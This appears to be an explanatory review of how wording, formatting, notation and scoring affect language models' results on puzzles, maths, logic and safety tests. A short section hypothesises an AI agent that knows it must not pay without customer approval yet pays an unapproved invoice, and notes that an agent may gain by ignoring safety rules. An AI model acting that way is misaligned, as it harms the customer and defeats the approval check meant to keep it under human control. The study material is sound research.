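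Other results fit both accounts equally well. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) gave models written strategies for decoding ciphers and found the largest gains on uncommon shifts. The strategies may have made up for a lack of familiar examples, or they may have worked as an outside aid of the kind described in prediction 3.

### A case where the accounts disagree

Comparing the Tower of Hanoi with the monster puzzle cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of familiarity, because the Tower has both lighter rules and more familiar text. A better test would pair light rules with unfamiliar text, as in a puzzle about three employees, Ann, Ben and Cal, who each work the morning, afternoon or night shift. Ann is the most senior and Cal the most junior. Only one person may change shifts at a time, and only if nobody more senior works the shift they are leaving or the one they are joining.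 This puzzle has the same structure as the Tower of Hanoi, with Ann as the smallest disk and the shifts as pegs.

The same situation can be written in four ways:

| | Listed by person | Listed by place |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday words | Ann: morning. Ben: morning. Cal: night. | Morning: Ben, Ann. Afternoon: nobody. Night: Cal. |
| Invented names | qz1: vurn. qz2: vurn. qz3: esk. | Vurn: qz2, qz1. Tolm: empty. Esk: qz3. |

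When the list is organized by person, the solver has to look through everyone to see who works the two shifts involved in a move. Listing people by shift, with the most senior person last in each row, means the solver only has to check the ends of two rows, because only the last person in a row can move, and only to a row that is empty or ends in someone more junior.

If load matters most, a model should do better with invented names listed by place than with everyday words listed by person, and if familiar text matters most, it should do worse. Both could matter, and this comparison would then show only which had the larger effect, so a tester should run all four combinations of wording and listing. The tester should also rate the load of each version before seeing any results, to avoid defining load as whatever the model does badly on. Three employees are probably too few to make the problem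 hard for today's models, but eight would give 3⁸ = 6,561 states.

### When the model knows the puzzle

A model may recognise the Tower of Hanoi despite the invented names and recall how to solve it. Recognition can distort the evidence in either direction. If the model recognises the puzzle only in its usual form, the gap between forms reflects memory but will look like support for prediction 1. If it recognises both forms, the gap may vanish even though the model is no better at applying unfamiliar rules.

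*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. In one of its riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the horse. In the altered version the cowboy rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on 30 genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 people in the study did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5% on those and 50.5% on the genuine ones.

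Fascendini and colleagues checked for memorisation by giving the models the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asking them to continue it. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. The altered riddles aren't isomorphs, because their answers differ, and many still end by asking how this is possible, which suggests a trick. None of the models used extended reasoning, so the result may not hold for models that do.

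A model may still recognise a problem after its names are removed. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new planning tasks of eight types and then replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of the renamed tasks, down from 245, and GPT-5 solved 152, down from 205. In its written working, Gemini identified four of the eight types from their structure alone, including the box-pushing game Sokoban. Recognition doesn't seem to explain Gemini's small loss, because it solved seven fewer tasks across the four types it recognised and seven fewer across the other four.

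Models' training text may also describe the experiments. *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on algebra problems that researchers originally designed to study isomorphs in people, so the problems may well be in that text. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that naming an experiment can change a model's behavior. The study used a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, where a group gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group unless the prompt named the experiment. It then conformed 83.3% of the time, or 39.2% when invented symbols replaced the lines. Two Llama models hardly conformed under either description. Studies of isomorphs could borrow this design, naming the puzzle in only some prompts and using both published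 and newly invented versions.

### Where people are a poor guide

The analogy is weakest on memory. People may forget a rule, but a model has the rules word for word in its prompt and can write down each new state as it goes, so the human explanation for prediction 2 doesn't apply directly. A model may still fail to use the right rule at the right moment, or lose track of a state it hasn't written down. Knowles and Delaney's participants, who could click to see the rules, are more comparable to models than people working from memory alone.

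Aids that suit people may not suit models. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to replace each letter in a sentence with its right-hand neighbour on a keyboard, which a person could do by looking at one. GPT-4 got no sentences right, and only 1% when the prompt included the keyboard's layout. A list of which letter becomes which raised this to 12%.

Even when people and models both do worse on a particular form of a problem, the reasons may differ. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) reviews several studies in which models' mistakes did not resemble people's. In one, models tended to answer "no" to survey-style questions in English, whereas people tend to agree. McCoy and colleagues add that there is often only one way to be right and many ways to be wrong, so tests designed for people can make models look more human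 than they are.

### From skill to values

The isomorph experiments measured skill, not values, so applying prediction 6 to safety rules goes beyond the human results. People gain nothing by breaking a puzzle's rules, while an AI agent that ignores a safety rule may finish its task sooner. But even in the puzzle, following the rules depended on more than skill, since Knowles and Delaney's penalty reduced illegal moves without making the rules any easier to apply.

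Suppose an agent must not send a payment without the customer's approval. It states this rule correctly when asked, but halfway through a long task it pays an invoice the customer hasn't approved. If load caused the mistake, such mistakes should become rarer when the software displays the approval status as the agent pays. If the agent still pays when the screen shows "not approved", load is a poor explanation and the agent's priorities are a more likely one.

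## How is sensitivity to representation measured, and how much does formatting alone change a score?

All six predictions compare a model's behaviour across different forms of a problem, and such comparisons can easily mislead. A model can get the same score in two forms while failing different questions in each. Its score can also drop sharply in a new form because the scoring software couldn't read its correct answers.

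### The parts of a sound test

A test needs a fixed set of items, each written in at least two forms, and every model should receive the same texts. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, reworded harmful requests in advance, mostly with translation software. If each model had done its own rewording, the test would have measured its skill at rewording as well as its caution, and some models would have refused to reword the requests.

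Someone then has to check that each rewriting keeps the meaning and the correct answer. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer. "Half an hour" may replace "30 minutes", but "72 hours" may not replace "8 days". Having two people check independently is safer, as Zhang and colleagues did for a sample of their restated problems. The checkers should finish before anyone sees the results, because they may be tempted to call a rewriting unfair once a model they favour has failed it.

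Thakur and colleagues may have marked a correct answer as a failure in one of their examples. The original problem gives the thicknesses of some books and asks for the total. One rewording turned it into a string of questions, and Microsoft's Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, which counted as a failure. The part of the rewording printed in the paper contains no measurements, so if the full version also left them out, Phi-4's reply was correct.

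The tester also has to run identical prompts several times to find the noise floor, which is how much results vary when the prompt stays the same. Zhou and colleagues sent each of 370 harmful requests to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times in its original wording. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero. Even so, 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats differed in wording, but no response changed from safe to unsafe. The floor may well be higher for other tasks and at higher temperatures, so testers have to measure it in each study. Five forms of a prompt give a model five chances to fail, so testers should compare them with five runs of one form.

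Because both forms use the same items, the statistical test should be a paired one, such as McNemar's. It ignores every item on which the model succeeds in both forms or fails in both. If b items fail only in the first form and c items only in the second, the test computes

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini received Zhou and colleagues' requests in Chinese, 24 responses became unsafe and 2 became safe, which gives 18.6. An exact version of the test, better for small counts, asks how often 26 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly. The answer is about once in 95,000. Anyone who runs many such tests needs a stricter threshold for each, since one in 20 will pass by luck.

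The last test is a control, a change that *should* alter the answer. Hasan and colleagues asked 29 models whether a conclusion about what is probable was true, and also whether the same conclusion was false, which reverses the correct answer. They scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions where "yes" is correct and one on questions where "no" is correct, so a model that always answers "yes" scores zero. Only nine of the 29 models beat chance on this measure.

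### Equal scores, different failures

Suppose a test has n items, each written in k forms, where aᵢⱼ is the model's answer to item i in form j and sⱼ is the share of items it gets right in form j. For example, a model might be given 100 requests that it should refuse, each written in two forms. It wrongly grants 10 requests in each form, including four that it grants in both. So it grants six requests only in the first form and six only in the second, and it refuses 84 in both.

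| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | (s₁ + … + sₖ) / k | 90% |
| Worst-form score | smallest sⱼ | 90% |
| Spread | largest sⱼ − smallest sⱼ | 0 points |
| Flip rate (two forms) | number of items with aᵢ₁ ≠ aᵢ₂, divided by n | 12% |
| Union rate | number of items failed in at least one form, divided by n | 16% |

Changing the form flips 12 answers, six in each direction, even though both failure rates are 10%. Someone who tries both wordings gets a bad response to 16 requests instead of 10. McNemar's test doesn't detect these flips because it tests whether one form is harder overall, and 6 − 6 is 0.

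Twelve flips show an effect of form only if they exceed the noise floor, which is the number of answers that change when the first form is run again. If failures in the two forms were unrelated, about one request in 100 would fail in both and 19 would fail in at least one. Here four fail in both, so some requests are probably hard to handle in any wording.

Spread and union rate tend to grow as the tester adds forms, and they cannot shrink. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing each form will fail at least one of 20 forms on about 64% of items. A union rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of forms.

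### Colons, dashes and capital letters

Formatting is the simplest case to test. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to it, though the models it tested are now outdated. The study assembled prompt formats from interchangeable parts, varying the capitalization of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the character after each label, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. The wording of the labels and the solved examples in the prompt stayed the same.

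Researchers tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using LLaMA-2 and Falcon-7B. The median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 accuracy points, but it reached 76 points on LLaMA-2-13B. A separate, larger search through 320 formats, which also covered GPT-3.5, found a spread of 87.6 points on LLaMA-2-70B. In one task, LLaMA-2-7B had to say which of four types of stereotype a passage involved, and removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among four labels would get about 25%, so with the colons in place the model was probably stuck on a label that was rarely correct, rather than simply confused.

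A format that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that a different format would reverse the result by at least two points. In 76% of these reversals, both differences were statistically significant. If two models with similar scores are tested in only one format, their ranking may therefore depend on which format the tester picked.

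### Smaller spreads, with large exceptions

*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) repeated much of this design with newer models. On ten tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Sclar and colleagues had found an average spread of 11.0 points for GPT-3.5.

The apparent fall of about 70% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 probably overstates the improvement, because GPT-3.5 was tested on 320 formats and testing more formats turns up worse ones. The small open models may not have improved at all. Even GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

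Noise also widens a spread, because a spread can't be negative. If 5% of answers changed at random on every rerun, the best and worst of ten runs of the same prompt on 1,000 questions would typically differ by about 1.5 points. Some of GPT-4.1's 3.2-point spread may therefore come from noise rather than formatting.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, where they changed only the character that separates the solved examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. On four open models, the best and worst characters gave scores 16 to 29 points apart, and scores varied almost as much for Llama 3.1 70B as for the 8B version. On GPT-4o the gap was 45.6 points, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?".

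The spread between GPT-4o's best and worst scores exaggerates how much the separator usually matters, because one odd choice, the question mark, accounts for most of it. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all the characters, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark's result was more than four standard deviations below that mean. A question mark is also a poor separator between examples, since it looks like part of a question. Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's average by 14.2 points, which suggests that the model had often failed to tell where one example ended and the next began.

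Results from 2026 are just as mixed, sometimes even for a single model. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares five ways of marking off segments of a prompt and finds a spread of only 2.6 points for Gemma 4 31B, averaged over 15 tasks. In *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), the same model picked the right answer from a supplied set 70.3% of the time when the prompt was raw text and 99.7% of the time when it was in the model's own chat format. The chat format did not help every model in that study.

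Newer commercial models can have the problem too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions in one legal task when the prompt followed the benchmark's standard format with solved examples, though "yes" was correct for only about half of them. With a simpler prompt, the share fell to 45.5%. The two prompts differed in more than layout, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 did well with the standard one, scoring above 87% on five tasks where GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67%.

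The format that works best still varies by model, as it did in 2023. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested models on calculating the flows in an electricity grid described in four formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was three times as large in its worst format as in its best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% of the right answer in about 38% of cases in every format. The format that gave Claude its smallest error more than doubled Gemini's. These ratios are rough because each format had only 50 cases.

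The steadiest results come from reasoning models. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts. One asked for the answer, another assigned the role of an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the third required a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Because finding no significant difference may only mean that a test was too small to detect one, Ku also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than some margin, in this case two points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed in every comparison. Two small models also showed no significant difference, but their results were too variable to establish equivalence.

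GPT-5's failure rates add up to 4.0%, so it can have failed at most 4% of the questions under one or more prompts. That is a strong result for this exam, but partly because the exam has become easy for these models, and a model that gets nearly everything right has few correct answers to lose. The same caution applies to *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, in which Xie, Liang and colleagues analysed 132,000 variants and reported that prompts with higher average performance also vary less.

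For strong models and ordinary layouts, the typical spread has fallen to a few points. Many of the remaining large effects come from forms that are rare in training text or blur the boundaries between parts of the prompt. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), for example, unfamiliar ways of grouping digits lowered arithmetic accuracy, and adding two worked examples recovered much of the loss. This fits McCoy and colleagues' account, in which models do better with common text, more closely than it fits one based on the load of applying rules.

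### How much of this is the scorer's fault?

Some testers compute the probability a model assigns to each answer option and count the most probable one as its choice, without having the model write an answer. Others let the model write freely and then search its response for an exact string, so "the second option" may be marked wrong when the key says "B". Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that these scoring methods produce much of the sensitivity that researchers have attributed to models.

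One study tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 prompt templates. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when its answers were scored by the probabilities it assigned to the options. The standard deviation was half a point when the model wrote out its answers and another language model judged them. The ranking of the four open models also became far more stable across templates with this second method.

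This comparison changes how the models respond as well as how they are scored, since the judged models wrote an answer while the others only supplied probabilities. Seleznyov and colleagues compared option probabilities with exact matching of written answers and found the probabilities steadier for all eight open models. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was 1.5 points with probabilities and 16 with written answers. Their prompts included two solved examples, which may have made the expected form of the answer clear. Neither scoring method seems reliably stable, but exact matching is risky when a model can phrase a correct answer in several ways.

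Hua and colleagues' data also contain evidence against the strongest version of their claim. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions were answered correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template, and only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Human readers don't reject a correct answer because of its phrasing, so rigid matching cannot explain why results on the remaining questions changed between templates.

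The two findings are compatible for the same reason as in the example of the 100 requests. The annotators' agreement statistic implies that two templates picked at random give different verdicts on at most about 9% of questions, and many of those changes cancel out in the average. Across 12 templates, the verdict changes at least once on 27% of questions. Without repeated runs of each template, nobody knows how much of that 27% is noise.

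Thakur and colleagues tested eight open models on about 20 rewordings of each problem, using a language model as judge throughout. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school maths problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% of them in *every* wording. They call the second figure "worst" accuracy, but it is 100% minus the union rate, not a worst-form score. They also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. This is largely arithmetic, because a model that starts at 95% can lose 95 points but gain only five.

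Small judging errors also add up when each problem has so many versions. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, a model that answers all 21 versions of a problem correctly will still appear to fail at least one of them 19% of the time. When Thakur and colleagues tried other models as the writer, checker and judge of the rewordings, the share of problems on which at least one rewording caused a failure fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. About a quarter of the measured effect therefore depended on which models filled those roles. The ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed.

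Changing the judge model has little effect on an ordinary average score. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash rescored answers that GPT-5 had already judged, and no model's score moved by more than 1.5 points. Scores this stable are precise enough to compare models ten points apart, but not to measure a spread of three points.

Some losses persist under lenient scoring. *The Format Tax* (2026) accepts a correct answer even if its format is invalid. Asking Qwen3-32B to reply in JSON, a machine-readable notation, still lowered its accuracy on maths problems by 6.4 points. The loss disappeared when the model reasoned before answering, or when it answered freely and converted the answer to JSON in a second step. So the model could solve the problems, but it did worse when it had to follow the notation at the same time.

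Other failures are harder to classify. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes models that copied the placeholder "ANSWER" from the instructions instead of replacing it with a number. No judge could find a correct answer in that output, although the model may have been able to produce one. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026), by contrast, reports a fairly clear scoring problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 30.1% of a set of mapping tasks but earned 85% in partial credit, and the paper attributes the gap to the model's tool calls not matching the form the scorer expected.

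*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) helps tell such cases apart by reporting one range for accuracy and another for the share of answers that the scoring software can read. If both fall together in some format, the first explanation to check is a scorer error or a malformed reply. If only accuracy falls, the format has probably affected how well the model solves the problem.

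## Do models still solve a problem when it is restated?

Formatting changes now lower strong models' scores by only a few points on most tasks, but a new cover story or notation changes far more of the text. The most direct test would be to give models the Tower of Hanoi and the two monster puzzles and compare the results, but nobody appears to have published one as of December 2026. The closest substitute is Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's set of renamed planning tasks. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks after the renaming, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only slightly fewer.

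Other researchers have restated maths, logic and coding problems. Their studies cover more models, but it is often harder to tell whether a restated problem is still the same one.

### Renaming the variables

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) renames the variables in 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard maths exam for undergraduates. Each problem is renamed in four ways. In a problem about a buoy of volume V, the descriptive version changes V to "volume" and the misleading version changes it to "surfacearea". The other two versions use unrelated nouns such as "calendar" and gibberish such as "mnbvcxza". Nothing else changes, so nobody has to judge whether the new version still means the same thing.

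Eighteen models attempted each version once. These four had the highest scores on the original problems:

| Model | Original | Descriptive names | Misleading names | Gibberish names | Rewritten core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 75.2% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | 59.0% | 55.9% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 52.8% | 49.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8% | 42.6% | 40.9% | 37.6% | 27.6% |

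Gibberish names lowered each of these models' scores by about five points. The newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell 11.8 points in a smaller check, but this was a net loss of only ten problems out of the 85 that gave a usable comparison.

Individual answers changed much more often than the average scores suggest. Across all 18 models, 30% of the problems solved in their original form were answered wrongly with descriptive names, yet overall scores hardly changed, so the models must have gained nearly as many problems as they lost. Hao and colleagues treat the losses as lost capability, but a model that solves a hard problem on only some attempts would produce the same pattern. If descriptive names do little harm, close to 30% would probably have gone wrong on a second attempt at the original problems too. The figure was 36% with gibberish names, so the gibberish itself may account for only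 about six points of it.

Earlier benchmarks didn't separate renaming from deeper changes. GSM-Symbolic (2024) put new numbers into templates made from school maths problems, and several successors mixed rewordings with changes to the structure of the problem. Hao and colleagues object that a single robustness score from such a mixture cannot show what went wrong. They also cite a 2026 benchmark in which 13 kinds of mechanical change to the text of competition problems had little effect on the best models.

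### Keeping the method and changing the problem

The last column of the table comes from a more drastic change. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 broke the official solution into steps, replaced a mathematical object with a different one, and worked out the resulting question and answer. The original buoy problem asks which proportions give a buoy with a cone at each end the greatest volume for a fixed surface area. The rewritten buoy has a single, shorter cone. The same five steps solve both problems, but the ratio of height to radius changes from 2√5/5 to about 1.552, the only positive root of a cubic equation.

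This lowered the four models' scores by 12.9 to 15.2 points, and the median drop across all 18 models was 10.3 points. Hao and colleagues conclude that the main remaining weakness of strong models is carrying a proof plan over to a new setting.

But the rewritten problem has a different answer and requires solving a different equation, so it isn't an isomorph of the original. Many of the rewritten problems are also harder. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the pairs without seeing any scores, it judged 487 of the new versions harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same. On those 537, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%, while the worst kind of renaming lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on the same problems. A language model's opinion of difficulty is a rough guide, but it suggests that much of the original ten-point drop came from harder problems. The rest of the drop is evidence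 about whether a model can reuse a method, which is a different question from whether it gives the same answer to the same problem.

### Picking the best wording afterwards

Zhang and colleagues asked whether models do better when a problem's presentation is improved, rather than worsened as in the renaming tests. They drew two separate sets of 1,064 problems from eight maths, logic and coding benchmarks, used a language model to rewrite them, and tested eight solvers with the same instruction to reason step by step.

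The rewrites took three forms. Decomposition lists the subgoals without giving their answers. Typed Reformulation turns the task into a different type of task, such as a calculation into a check. Concept Reduction removes the story, and its most abstract level is nearly symbolic. The rewriting model was never given the correct answer.

An automatic filter then checked for missing numbers, altered units and leaked answers, and GPT-4o compared each rewrite with its original. Two annotators also checked a sample of 240 rewrites and agreed on whether each was legitimate in 95% of cases. Their agreement was lower on Concept Reduction, only modestly better than chance, partly because they rejected so few rewrites.

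In the first set, accuracy on the original wording ranged from 42.5% for Llama 3.1 8B to 63.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. (The paper's text gives 43.7%, GPT-4o-mini's score, as the minimum.) If a problem counts as solved when the model gets at least one version right, accuracy rises to between 80.0% and 86.4%, an average gain of 27.6 points.

This gain is inflated because someone used the answer key to pick a version the model had solved. Each problem had at least five rewrites, so the model had at least six chances, counting the original. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem in any wording would succeed at least once in six attempts about 98% of the time. It would appear to gain 48 points even though the rewording made no difference.

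Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on GPT-4o-mini:

| What GPT-4o-mini received | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| The original, once | 43.7% |
| The original, three times | 50.3% |
| The original, six times | 54.8% |
| The original and five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| The original and a fixed set of designed rewrites | 76.0% |

Six attempts at the original problem account for about a third of the rise from 43.7% to 76.0%. Free paraphrases account for about half of the rise, and the 15.7 points they leave unexplained are the best evidence that the designed rewrites help in ways that extra attempts and casual rewording don't.

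However, GPT-4o-mini may be an unusual case. Decomposition is a cleaner comparison because each problem had only one such rewrite, so there was no selecting among several. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 19.3 points, but the other seven models gained only 2.4 points on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 2.7 points.

The examples also leave it unclear whether the rewrites made the reasoning easier or supplied missing information. One coding task asked GPT-4o-mini to add a tuple to a list. The model altered the existing list and failed the test. When a rewrite asked what the list should look like afterwards, the model returned a new list and passed. The original instruction was arguably ambiguous, so the rewrite may have helped by specifying the output the test required. Breaking a problem into subgoals raises a similar doubt, because working out the subgoals is often part of solving the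 problem.

Choosing rewrites before seeing the results avoids the inflation. For the second set of problems, GPT-4o chose between the original and a rewrite using a table of what had worked on the first set. The table showed, for example, that Decomposition had helped with searching and classifying, while Typed Reformulation had cut accuracy on both by about 24 points. With the table, GPT-4o rewrote 199 problems, and average accuracy on them rose by 11.0 points. Without the table, it rewrote 208 problems, and accuracy on them fell by 5.6 points.

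Randomly chosen rewrites are the best baseline because they went through the same quality filter as those chosen with the table. They raised accuracy by 0.8 points, so matching the kind of rewrite to the problem seems to add about ten points. But most of the benefit went to weak models. Llama 3.1 8B gained 31.2 points on its rewritten problems, while GPT-5-mini gained 2.0. The rule left four in five problems unchanged, so average accuracy on the whole set rose only from 61.7% to 63.8%.

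Even this small gain calls for some caution. When GPT-4o chose without the table, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 6.7 points on the whole set but by only 1.0 point on the problems GPT-4o had rewritten, so nearly all of the drop must have come from problems whose wording had not changed. The drop could be noise between runs or an error in the table, but it is three times the average benefit.

### Geometry, algebra and logic

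A geometry problem can describe a triangle by its sides and angles, by the coordinates of its corners, or by vectors. In *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026) wrote 158 school problems in all three ways and gave them to 11 models. The vector form was usually the hardest. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 60% of the problems with sides and angles, 53% with coordinates and 46% with vectors. GPT-5.2 solved 56%, 54% and 49%.

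The paired results show that this isn't just chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 25 problems only in ordinary form and four only with vectors. For GPT-5.2, the counts were 14 and three.

Two forms of the same problem may not be equally demanding. If a right triangle's short sides are 5 and 12, its area is half their product. In vector form, the solver first has to subtract coordinates to find two sides, then compute a cross product and its length. Jawandhia and colleagues list this extra arithmetic as one possible explanation, along with the rarity of vector problems in training text.

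They also had six models convert each problem to ordinary form before solving it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 45% to 97% on the vector problems and from 58% to 95% on the ordinary problems, which needed no conversion. They take the first gain as proof that the model could already solve the vector problems, but the second gain suggests that conversion can't explain most of the improvement. The extra step may have let the model do more reasoning before it answered.

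The scoring may also have differed. Jawandhia and colleagues prove that a model cannot be right in all three forms more often than it gives the same answer in all three, since each problem has only one right answer. In the conversion experiment, five of the six models appear to break this rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in all three forms on 91.8% of problems but gave the same answer in all three on only 74.1%. This may be because the scorers accepted both 1/2 and 0.5 as correct but didn't count them as the same answer. No model breaks the rule in the original experiment, but GPT-5.2 gave the same *wrong* answer in all three forms on about 35% of the problems. That is a suspiciously high rate for school problems and could mean the answer key contains errors.

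*Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* tests five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 85 algebra problems in three forms: a story, an equation, and the equation put into words. The models either gave only a final answer or wrote a Python program to compute it.

Accuracy varied modestly between the three forms. Having models write code did not reliably close the gaps, and for Llama 3.3 70B the gap widened. Code had a statistically clear but very small effect on overall accuracy on stories and equations. It also introduced new kinds of errors, and most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors with code came from breaking the rules about what its output could contain, not from bad mathematics.

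These forms are not quite equivalent either. In one story, George rides out of town at 20 miles an hour and walks back at 3, the trip takes six hours, and the question is how far he went. The matching equation, x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6, gives the one-way distance, but a reader of the story could reasonably answer with the round-trip distance. The equation also leaves out the step of turning the story into algebra, which is the difficult part for many students.

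Small changes in phrasing can change a model's answers to logic questions. Hasan and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 64 points between logically equivalent questions such as "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?". In ordinary English, however, people often use the second phrasing to seek agreement. A model that answers "yes" to it may have learned this convention, so part of the gap may reflect the question's ambiguity.

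### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Apple, June 2025) made the Tower of Hanoi central to a public argument about whether reasoning models can reason. The models had to write out every move, and a tower of N disks needs at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small towers but failed beyond about eight disks, where they also began to write less.

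The puzzle's cover story stayed the same, and the dispute was about the form of the answer. Critics led by Alex Lawsen argued that the models had hit limits on output length.

The limit of 64,000 tokens matters only if the model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step. At about five tokens per move, writing out the 255 moves for eight disks once takes about 1,300 tokens, but rewriting the list at every step takes 5 × 127², or about 81,000 tokens, for just seven disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* reports a rerun in which no answer reached the limit of 30,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.1 and their reasoning counterparts still collapsed by eight disks, although the reasoning models did better.

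Another possible explanation is that small errors add up. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* estimates a model's chance of a perfect solution as p raised to the number of moves, where p is the probability of getting each move right. If p is 99.9%, the chance is 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and 2% for twelve. A sudden collapse can therefore come from a small, steady error rate, and doesn't by itself show that the model no longer understands the puzzle.

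Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to remove the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and starting each new prompt from the position the model had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks. Their conclusion that output limits do not fully explain the failures seems right, but splitting the task doesn't stop errors from accumulating, because all 255 moves still have to be correct.

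When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and had trouble with as few as four disks. They mostly made legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions.

Models fell into similar loops in an interactive version of the puzzle. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved one disk per tool call. The software blocked illegal moves, displayed the new position and kept a record of earlier moves. This should have helped if the main difficulty was keeping track of the disks, but both models failed at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution. When they returned to a position in the eight-disk puzzle, they repeated a continuation they had already tried about 40% of the time.

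The paper suggests that a model asked to list all its moves at once can recite a solution it saw in training, while playing move by move takes it away from what it has seen. That fits better with McCoy and colleagues' account, in which common text is easier for models, than with an account based on memory load. But each model played each puzzle only once, and the interactive test did not include the reasoning models.

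*The Illusion of Thinking* also used a river-crossing puzzle, but the test was flawed because the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three people. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a much shorter puzzle but one that leaves little room for error.

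Somewhat newer models still have similar limits. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits* covers nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and six models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. All six models are older than today's strongest, so those thresholds may have changed. The form of the answer also matters, since a recursive program of a few lines can print the Tower of Hanoi moves for any number of disks.

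### How the predictions fare

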